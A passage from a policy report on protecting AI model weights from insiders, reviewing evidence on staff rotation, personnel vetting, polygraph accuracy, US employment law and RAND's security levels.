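Employers and governments adopted rotation before anyone had measured whether it prevents corruption. In June 1998, the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive posts. In 2003, the members of the World Customs Organization recommended rotation and the random allocation of inspections, according to U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*.

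No published study appears to have tested rotation under dual authorization in computing. The nearest evidence comes from studies of bribery games, pollution auditors, loan officers and accountants. Some isolate the effect of rotation well but use tiny sums of money, while others involve real misconduct but can't separate the effect of rotation from that of other changes.

### Bribery games with changing partners

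Abbink (1999) tested rotation in a laboratory game, described in *Staff Rotation*, the working paper for a study published in 2004. One player, the firm, could offer a bribe to another, the official. The official accepted or refused it, then chose between an honest and a dishonest decision. The honest decision paid each of them 36 talers, the experiment's currency. The dishonest one paid the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers.

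An official therefore lost 6 talers by favoring the firm, unless a bribe made up for it. Bribes tripled in value before reaching the official, so a bribe of 6 talers and a small fee left both players with 48 talers. Each time an official accepted a bribe, there was a 0.3% chance that the computer would expel both players and cancel their earnings.

The 54 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, played 30 rounds, and the computer re-matched firms and officials each round. Abbink compared them with 18 pairs who had played the same game with fixed partners.

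| | Fixed partners | New partners each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Share of rounds with the dishonest decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

Dishonest decisions fell by more than bribes did because officials who took a bribe also became more likely to decide honestly anyway. Officials refused bribes about as often as before. Firms had less reason to reward a helpful official, since they would probably face someone else in the next round.

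The fixed pairs had played in earlier sessions, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Abbink used the same software and almost identical instructions, and the change of date is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The stakes are a bigger limitation, since participants earned an average of about €18. The instructions also never mentioned bribery.

Later experiments also found that rotation reduces bribed decisions, but their results differ on whose behavior changes. In a pair of experiments in China and Germany, officials in both countries more often kept the bribe without returning the favor when their partners changed. The German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but the change in the Chinese firms' offers could have been due to chance. *An Experimental Analysis of Bribery Game*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, also found that corruption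 was easier to achieve between fixed partners.

Rotation protects partly because some officials take a bribe and then don't return the favor. An engineer could guard against that by paying the approver only after the copy is made, if the approver agrees to wait. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favor, in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer dishonest decisions. So rotation can have some effect even when a bribed approver is certain to return the favor.

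### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. The rules allowed an audit firm to work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the customer.

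Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The other half came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
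2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that factories under the old system reported paying.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but when independent engineers took the same measurements, 59% of their readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, and the factories responded by polluting less.

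Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just bringing in more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements has a reason to invent them. Random assignment alone would presumably have achieved much less than 80%.

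Under the old system, scheduled rotation with a three-year limit did not prevent widespread falsification, perhaps because each new auditor would also depend on the factory for payment. A developer would recreate this problem if it rotated approvers who all depended on the requester's manager for pay and promotion.

Developers could imitate the repeat measurements by having a separate team re-examine a random fifth of approvals. An approver who let through ten false requests would then have an 89% chance of having at least one re-examined. For a single false request the chance is only 20%, and the re-examination would come after the copy had been made.

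### Loan officers and their successors

Rotation can produce a similar check without a separate team, because whoever takes over a job may discover what their predecessor hid. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a draft of a paper published in 2010, studied this at a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank's policy was to move loan officers to different borrowers after about three years. The data cover 100 officers and 1,248 borrowing firms.

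Officers graded each firm's risk from 1, the safest, to 5. They had a reason to hide bad news, because a struggling borrower reflected badly on the officer who had arranged the loan. Grades of 2 given at the end of an officer's second year with a firm predicted no more defaults than grades of 1, after allowing for the grades other banks gave the same firms. By the end of the third year, when rotation was imminent, the grades had become informative again, and firms graded 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms graded 1.

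Career incentives help explain the change. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. But if a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Officers who expected a successor were therefore better off reporting bad news themselves.

Rotation in Hertzberg and colleagues' study was not random, but its timing depended on when each officer had started with a firm, not on how the firm was doing. They found the same improvement where the officer ended up staying, so the expectation of rotation was enough. Risk grades that a computer calculated from the firms' accounts and payment records showed no such pattern.

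Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who probably had less to gain from a good reputation. The study also concerns employees who hid poor results, which they could do without an accomplice.

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation made lending worse at an Indian bank with a similar three-year policy. The study examined 43,771 one-year loans to farmers, issued by 44 officers at 14 rural branches. Officers in the last year of a posting knew that many of their new loans would fall due under a successor. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the last month were 22% more likely.

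Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers who were due to leave took less care in choosing borrowers. The handover might also have contributed to these defaults, for instance because the new officer didn't know the farmers, but that wouldn't explain why loans also did worse when the first officer was due to leave and then stayed on.

They attribute the difference from Argentina to how much a successor could verify. The Argentine officers worked with company accounts and regular payments, while the Indian officers relied mainly on personal judgments about small farmers, who kept few records and owed nothing until the end of the loan. If a farmer defaulted, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had neglected to follow up. The threat of discovery seems to have worked where the bank had a record, since officers near the end of their posting were less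 likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted on an earlier loan.

An approver about to rotate out has the same temptation to let a doubtful request through. If the log contains only a name and a time, a successor can't tell whether the approver checked anything. The successor could judge the decision if the log also showed the destination, the project plan the approver consulted and the engineer's answers. The successor also needs time to read old approvals, so a developer would have to make that reading part of the job.

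### Mandatory rotation of audit partners

Many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over to a new partner after a fixed number of years. Regulators hope the new partner will take a fresh look at the accounts and be less attached to the client. These rules have produced a lot of data, but the studies have no randomly chosen control group.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found no evidence that rotating audit partners in the US materially improved audits. Their only statistically significant result, which they call somewhat limited, suggested that accounts were more likely to contain a material misstatement after a rotation, particularly when the audit firm itself was fairly new to the client.

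In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improves them. Audit hours rose after a rotation without a clear gain in quality. Some firms had the next partner shadow the current one before the handover, which preserves knowledge of the client but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

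These findings are consistent with the bribery games. If few audit partners have a corrupt relationship with their client, rotation can prevent little corruption, and its drawbacks are easier to detect than its benefits. The same could be true of approvers at a company with honest staff. A null result in such a setting is weak evidence about how rotation would affect the rare corrupt pair.

People can also get around rotation rules. In China, partners must leave an audit after five years. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) found that a considerable number left voluntarily in their fourth year and returned a year later. These partners were significantly less likely to criticize the accounts in the year before they left and in the first two years after they came back, even though the quality of the accounts had declined. The partners who filled in for them did no better.

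Someone who serves four years, takes one off and serves another four has been in charge for eight of the nine years. A developer should therefore count the total time an approver and a requester have worked together, and require a long enough break before they work together again.

### What the fraud survey can tell us

In ACFE's 2022 survey, fraud victims with job rotation or mandatory leave had median losses at least 50% lower than victims without them. The frauds against victims with these controls also lasted at most half as long before anyone discovered them.

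This association does not show that rotation halves losses. A company that can afford to rotate its staff may also have a hotline, surprise audits and software that looks for unusual payments, and ACFE found similar associations for those controls. The survey also combines rotation with leave, so its figures don't separate the two.

The survey's omission of undiscovered frauds can also distort the median loss. A company might discover three frauds, costing $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, for a median loss of $200,000. If it had rotated its staff, it might have discovered the same three frauds and two small ones it would otherwise have missed, costing $20,000 and $30,000. The median would then be $100,000, half as much, even though rotation had prevented nothing. The survey would also leave out any fraud that rotation had deterred.

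### Seven years at one desk in Mumbai

In February 2018, the state-owned Punjab National Bank disclosed fraudulent transactions worth about $1.8 billion at a single Mumbai branch. The fraud involved letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that a bank will repay an overseas lender if the bank's customer does not. The overseas lenders relied on messages sent over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions.

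Banks protect such messages with a form of dual authorization called maker and checker. One employee, the maker, enters the message, and another, the checker, must approve it before it goes out. The bank told India's Central Bureau of Investigation that a deputy manager had issued guarantees for companies linked to the jeweler Nirav Modi. According to its complaint, the companies had no approved credit limit and had not put down the required cash deposit, and nobody had entered the guarantees in the bank's accounting system. Investigators arrested the deputy manager and a junior clerk, and alleged that they had issued the guarantees together.

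If the allegation is true, the rule failed because two employees cooperated, although the clerk may simply have deferred to the deputy manager's rank.

The deputy manager worked in the branch's foreign exchange department from 2010 until he retired in May 2017, though under the usual policy he should have moved after about three years. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked the branch for new guarantees. The staff now in charge demanded a full cash deposit, and the companies replied that they had received guarantees before without one. The staff then searched the branch's system and found no record of the earlier guarantees.

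The deputy manager had not been moved for about seven years, and the scheme came to light within eight months of his departure. Investigators alleged that the companies used new guarantees to repay loans backed by old ones. Such a scheme needs someone at the bank to keep renewing it, and the Federal Reserve's guidance on leave is meant to expose this kind of fraud. A successor appointed in 2013 might well have discovered it four years earlier, although one who was also corrupt or inattentive might not have.

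The bank also lacked a daily comparison of its SWIFT messages with its accounts, which could have revealed the guarantees without moving any staff. After the disclosure, the Reserve Bank of India told banks to connect the two systems, and the Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body, told state-owned banks to transfer officers who had been in place for more than three years. As in Gujarat, several remedies were introduced together, so a later fall in fraud could not be credited to rotation alone.

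Modi denies wrongdoing. A London judge ruled in February 2021 that he had a case to answer in India, and the High Court dismissed his appeal against extradition in November 2022. In October 2025, a court in Antwerp approved the extradition of his uncle, Mehul Choksi. Investigators say Choksi's companies also received guarantees, and he too denies wrongdoing. These rulings concern whether the two men can stand trial in India and are not findings of guilt.

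### From repeated bribes to a single theft

Rotation would have been much more effective against the alleged scheme in Mumbai, which needed new guarantees for years, than it could be against someone who copies a model's weights once. An approver who starts the week after such a theft will discover it only if they review earlier log entries.

The bribery games probably overstate the benefit of rotation for a similar reason. In Abbink's experiment, fixed partners could reward each other in later rounds, and rotation removed most of this incentive. An engineer and an approver who plan a single theft don't need later rounds, so rotation doesn't remove their incentive. They are more like the rotated partners in the experiment, who still made the dishonest decision 14.3% of the time. Abbink also notes that people have bribed officials over the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and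 an official may never deal with each other again.

But fixed partners also had a shared past, which can matter in a one-time theft. An approver who has worked with an engineer for five years may trust them enough to discuss a crime. The games can't show how much this matters, because changing partners removed both the shared past and the expected future. An experiment could separate the two by having some people work honestly with the same partner for several weeks while others changed partners every day. Everyone would then get one unexpected chance for a large dishonest gain with their current partner.

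The results from Argentina apply here only if the thieves fear being discovered after the theft, and people who expect to share $20 million and leave the country may not.

Assigning an approver at random after each request seems the most promising form of rotation against a single theft, because the requester can't know in advance who the approver will be, whether or not the two will work together again. The Gujarat experiment supports random assignment only in combination with independent pay and repeat checks, so a developer that adopts it should probably adopt those as well.

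Developers would struggle to measure the effect of rotation on their own staff. Suppose 2% of approvers would accept a bribe from a long-standing colleague and 1% would accept one from a stranger. An experiment that offered fake bribes would need about 2,300 approvers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If a developer had only 20 approvers, most likely nobody in either group would accept, whether or not rotation worked.

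## What can vetting reveal about an approver?

Rotation changes who approves a request, but not how honest the approvers are. Vetting is meant to keep dishonest people out of the approver pool and so lower p in the probability model. How much it lowers p depends on how well an investigator can tell a future thief from everyone else, and on how long a favorable result remains true.

### How the US government vets people

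Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide for people applying to work for the US government, describe up to six steps:

1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job requires classified information, sponsors the applicant for a security clearance.
2. The applicant completes a questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints.
3. The agency carries out an initial screening and may grant interim clearance.
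4. An investigator compares the answers with records and, for some jobs, interviews the applicant.
5. An adjudicator reads the investigator's file and decides whether the applicant is eligible.
6. The agency enrolls the person in continuous vetting.

Clearance applicants fill out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Adjudicators weigh the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, finances, alcohol and psychological conditions. Few findings disqualify anyone automatically. Adjudicators consider how serious and how recent the conduct was and whether the person has changed, so an engineer who ran up gambling debts at 22 and repaid them may well pass. Hiding the debts would be worse, because the government treats a deliberate omission as a serious breach of trust.

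The steps differ in how much they can establish. A records check can show conclusively that an applicant never earned a degree they claim. An interview can uncover things no record contains, but the interviewer has to judge whether the answers are true. The adjudicator has the hardest task, predicting conduct from circumstances. Debt may make a bribe more tempting, but most people in debt never take one.

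A form can also miss the relationship that matters. Anthony Black, the guard who helped rob the Brink's-Mat warehouse, would have had to list his sister on a form that asked about close relatives, but not necessarily the robber who lived with her.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test works badly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Its example assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of producing a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person.

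The examiners have to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The table compares a strict setting with a lenient one. The last three rows follow from the others.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Innocent people flagged per spy caught | 200 | 20 |
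| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The strict setting flags 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about 1,600 people. The lenient setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would be correct 99.9% of the time, because only ten of the 10,000 employees are spies.

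Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, at least 83% of those who fail are guilty. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy does. It also found that the same reasoning applies to any screening method of similar accuracy.

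Real spies are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. Taylor and Snow (2010) put the share of people with access to classified information who ever commit treason at fewer than 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the strict setting would flag about 20,000 innocent people for each spy it caught. The true rate could be higher, because nobody can count undiscovered spies.

An accuracy of 0.90 is also optimistic. The National Research Council drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening uses broader questions, such as whether a person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. Examinees can also try to distort the results, for example by silently counting backward to alter the body's response to a question, according to IT World Canada.

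The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that testing might deter some people from spying and lead others to confess, as long as they believed it worked. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories were a focus of the study, issued a rule in October 2006 that ended polygraph screening without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

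### What screening does for a pair of approvers

A company choosing approvers faces an easier problem than an agency hunting for spies, because it can leave a doubtful person out of the pool without accusing them of anything. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and p is 1%, so 10 are corrupt. A test as accurate as the strict setting would catch 8 of the 10 and flag about 158 honest people. About 834 people would pass, and each would have a 0.24% chance of being corrupt.

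Screening reduces the risk from an independent pair by a much larger factor than the risk from one person. The chance that both approvers are corrupt falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 174,000, a 94% reduction. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the chance falls from about 11 in 10,000 to 2.4 in 10,000. Screening is still useful in that case, but it removes less than 80% of the risk.

Vetting can even raise the correlation. A company that prefers approvers who are easy to investigate may end up with people who served in the same military unit or recommended one another. Suppose this lowers p from 1% to 0.5% but raises r from 0.05 to 0.15. The chance of a corrupt pair would rise from about 6 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000, even though each approver is more trustworthy.

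Investigators normally assess one person at a time, so they may never ask how two approvers know each other. A developer could ask approvers to declare any family ties, shared homes, loans or business interests they have with colleagues. It could then keep connected people from approving each other's requests, without anyone having to predict who will become a thief.

### When trusted people turn

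A background investigation covers a person's life up to the day the investigation ends. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses after 1947. One of them, John Walker, had been in the Navy for more than ten years before he first sold secrets. The Pentagon's research center on personnel security dates from 1986, the year after Walker's arrest, and according to Herbig, it exists because of his case.

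Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, so vetting at the start could not have revealed his spying. He passed the agency's polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. Ana Montes, by contrast, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so better vetting at the start might have stopped her.

Most known American spies volunteered, and the volunteers began spying at a median age of 30. The median was 35 for those recruited by a foreign intelligence service. These ages don't show how long each spy had held a clearance, but many people of 30 or 35 have been in their jobs for years. An investigator who cleared one of them at 24 would have had to predict a later divorce, debt or grudge.

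Initial vetting can lose its benefit if even a small share of honest employees turn corrupt each year. Suppose screening lowers p from 1% to 0.24%, as in the example above, and 0.2% of honest employees turn corrupt every year. After five years, about 1.2% of the original group would be corrupt, more than before screening.

### Continuous vetting

The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances roughly every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert the agency to new problems. The Federation of American Scientists reported that agencies had enrolled more than two million people by January 2021, nearly half of everyone with a clearance.

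Enrollment figures don't show how many threats the system catches. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggested that Congress require performance measures for the programs, and it considers a law Congress passed in December 2022 to have done so. Counting alerts alone would favor a system that flags thousands of minor problems, such as unpaid parking fines. Useful measures would include how many alerts lead to a real concern and how many known offenders produced no alert beforehand.

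Automated checks can only find what leaves a record. An approver may never trigger an alert if a foreign intelligence service pays them in cryptocurrency and they don't spend it. The checks are also less useful against somebody who agrees to collude quickly. An engineer might receive an offer on Monday and accept it on Thursday, long before their bank balance changes.

### Reliability checks on nuclear weapons crews

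The US military's Personnel Reliability Program adds the judgment of colleagues and supervisors. It covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense manual governing the program cites the weapons' destructive power and the political consequences of an accident or an unauthorized act as reasons for special treatment.

No test can prove that a person is reliable, so the program treats people as reliable unless something indicates otherwise. After an initial screening, supervisors and coworkers keep watching a person's health, attitude, behavior and work. A certifying official must temporarily or permanently remove anyone who no longer seems to meet the standard.

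Temporary removal would suit AI developers. An approver going through a bitter divorce could stop approving requests for two months and then return, without anyone having to decide whether they had become dishonest. But people will hide such problems if they expect removal to damage their careers. Someone who drinks too much may avoid treatment because they could lose their certification over a doctor's note.

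Procedural rights can reduce that fear. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) reports that the Army and Navy let people answer a notice of decertification in writing. The Navy also lets them appeal the reviewing official's decision, while the Air Force only lets them ask a higher authority to reconsider.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test by texting each other answers. By the end of the month, it had suspended 92 officers, almost half of the launch officers at the base, for allegedly cheating or knowing about it and not reporting it. All of the base's launch officers worked under the reliability program.

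Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the officers felt driven to score 100%, although 90% was enough to pass, because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

The cheating case shows that individually screened people can develop a shared habit of breaking a rule. Checks on their debts, drinking and mental health would not have revealed it, because the pressure came from the job. However, cheating on a test is a far smaller offense than misusing a nuclear weapon, and officers who shared answers might well have refused to do anything dangerous.

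The program also depends on coworkers to report misconduct, and at Malmstrom many coworkers were taking part or staying silent. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into illegal drug possession. If half of a group is involved, two people drawn from it at random will both be involved about a quarter of the time. Random assignment offers little protection against behavior this common, so someone outside the group needs to check its work.

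The scandal was one of several reasons for reviews of the whole US nuclear force that year. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* tracks 247 recommendations from those reviews and describes later changes to the Air Force's reliability program.

### Five sensitivity levels for AI developers

Private companies have less information than the government and fewer powers to obtain it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to approximate government clearances within those limits. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, and the company reviews the assignments each year.

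Everyone completes what the draft calls a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modeled on the government form but checked only against sources that a company can lawfully use. Other requirements become stricter at higher levels:

| Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Disclosure packet | All five levels |
| Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Added at SenL-3 |
| Interviews with the employee and references | SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
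| Notice of travel | Added at SenL-4 |
| Restrictions after leaving the job | Added at SenL-5 |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5 |

Moving to a more sensitive job also triggers a new screening, as does a warning from continuous monitoring. This monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of what a custodian does on restricted systems.

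Thirteen months is much shorter than the five or ten years between the government's old reinvestigations, but it is still a long gap. If an approver turns corrupt at a random time, the next screening is six and a half months away on average. If each screening has a 50% chance of detecting the change, the company will take nineteen and a half months on average to find out, which is far longer than an engineer and an approver need to copy the weights.

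In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it is adequate against the foreign governments they have in mind. Lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime, but someone who lies in a private employer's disclosure packet usually risks only the job. A company also can't search classified intelligence to see whether an applicant's business contact works for a foreign intelligence service.

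The draft does not settle how to screen people outside the United States or employees who are not US citizens. An applicant who grew up in a country with no accessible court or credit records may appear to have a clean history because the company can't see it. A longer interview might help, but the company would then have to compare what one applicant said in an interview with what another applicant's documents show.

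### What US law restricts

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or employees. Its narrow exceptions include one for investigating a specific loss when the employer reasonably suspects the employee. The law does not bind the government, which can also test some contractors' staff in defense and intelligence work. An AI developer without such a contract generally can't use the polygraph to choose approvers, though the National Research Council's findings suggest that the developer loses little as a result.

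Other laws govern the reports that employers buy from background-check companies. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. The applicant can then point out errors, such as a criminal record in it that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

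California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, requires more when an investigation covers a person's character or way of life. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that employers must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. His objection is reasonable when the report would reveal an intelligence source. Most vetting files contain no such information, and candidates who can read their files can correct mistakes in them.

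Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether close monitoring of employees is feasible in California or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. A developer with offices in both states might have to use different methods for approvers in the same pool.

Federal civil rights law forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin. A separate immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. Both make exceptions for certain government-imposed requirements, but a developer can't create such an exception by deciding that its models are important to national security. It can ask every candidate for an approver's job about financial ties to foreign governments, but excluding everyone born in China could be illegal discrimination by national origin.

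Birthplace is also a poor way to find spies. FAS, summarizing a 2008 study by Herbig, reported that 65% of American spies were native-born. Birthplace could still be correlated with spying, because the native-born share of people with clearances may be higher than that. Suppose that 10% of a million cleared employees were born abroad and that they account for 35 of 100 spies. They would be almost five times as likely to spy as their native-born colleagues, but excluding them all would remove 99,965 loyal people and leave 65 spies in place.

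US export rules for military technology already allow a more precise test than nationality in some cases. According to Just Security, nationality alone does not bar certain transfers to a company's foreign employees if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. This evidence is about what a person does, and an investigator can update it when the person's circumstances change.

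### What the government could add

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," but the memorandum does not require it or specify who would make the final decision about an employee.

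Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. For example, a developer would learn that it should not make an engineer an approver, but not that an intelligence agency had intercepted the engineer's messages. This would fill the largest gap in private vetting. However, the engineer could not answer evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen, so the government would need an independent review of its recommendations.

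Ordinary security clearances would not solve the problem for most developers. Walsh and colleagues note that applicants must be US citizens and that an agency must sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. Model weights that a private company trained for its own use are usually not classified, so a program for AI developers would need a new legal basis or wider use of classified contracts. Thiergart and colleagues raise both possibilities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, including personnel security, to protect AI systems.

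Under a United Kingdom scheme, the government vets employees of private firms who will work on certain official contracts, and their employer looks after them afterwards. Guidance from UK Government (2021) says the scheme should give these employees the same "aftercare" as vetted civil servants. An employer is better placed than a distant agency to notice that an approver has become withdrawn or angry, but it may hesitate to report an engineer it badly needs.

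### Privacy, fairness and recruitment

This kind of vetting gives an employer information most people would not willingly share, including debts, medical problems and relationships. Managers could use that information against an employee who complains about safety or tries to organize a union. The National Research Council warned that screening can lower morale among innocent people, because they know a false result could put them under suspicion.

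A developer can limit the damage from vetting by keeping the files away from managers and telling them only whether a person may act as an approver. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires investigators to treat people with fairness, dignity and respect and forbids unlawful discrimination. A private program could adopt the same duties and add a right of appeal to someone outside the security team. Vetting would still be intrusive, so the developer also has to show that the job is sensitive enough to justify it.

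The number of people screened makes a large difference. A test that wrongly flags 16% of honest people would flag about 800 innocent people if a company screened all 5,000 of its employees, but only about 8 if it screened just 50 approvers and administrators. The ratio of innocent to corrupt people among those flagged would be no better, but a security team could investigate 8 cases carefully and would have little chance of doing so with 800.

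Recruiters have a further objection, because AI developers depend heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated in other countries. If vetting treats all of them as presumptive risks, some will work elsewhere, possibly for a foreign competitor. In trying to protect its weights, a developer would then have lost people who could help a rival reproduce them.

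Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to each employee's access. Most employees would need only basic checks, and the strictest would apply to the few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards. A researcher who objected to an interview about their finances could still do research without becoming an approver. This works only if the company's systems are designed so that ordinary research doesn't require direct access to the weights. Otherwise the company must either vet nearly every researcher deeply or accept that people it has barely checked can copy the model.

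## What do AI security standards and developers say about insiders?

Vetting, rotation and dual authorization all leave some risk from insiders, so a developer has to decide which attackers its security must be able to stop, and whether those include its own employees. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND gave AI companies a common scale for that decision, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the kind of attacker each should defeat. RAND defined the levels after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats. Later standards and company policies have borrowed these levels.

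### Attackers and security levels

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
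| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company that meets SL2 may have strong passwords and prompt software updates but no specific defense against an engineer who wants to sell the weights.

RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment, although some of the measures differ. An employee usually has much less money and expertise than a gang but starts with access. The categories are cumulative, so an attacker at SL4 or SL5 can have someone inside the company as well as a large budget.

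RAND describes the measures it lists for each level as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed on basic points about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Even so, they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort.

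### How hard is it to recruit an employee?

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Three of them involve recruiting or planting an employee. Candidate placement means training someone and helping them win a sensitive job. RAND gives these scores:

| Attacker | Bribery | Extortion | Candidate placement |
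|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal group or insider | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leading state group | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Top-priority state operation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4 once the attacker is an organized group, so a developer has reason to worry about them even if no foreign government is targeting it. Planting an employee takes more patience, and only states score above 1 for it.

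These numbers are rough averages of opinion. Each is for the most capable attacker in its category against an ordinary technology company with SL1 security. They don't measure how much dual authorization would help, and there is no separate score for recruiting a second employee after the first.

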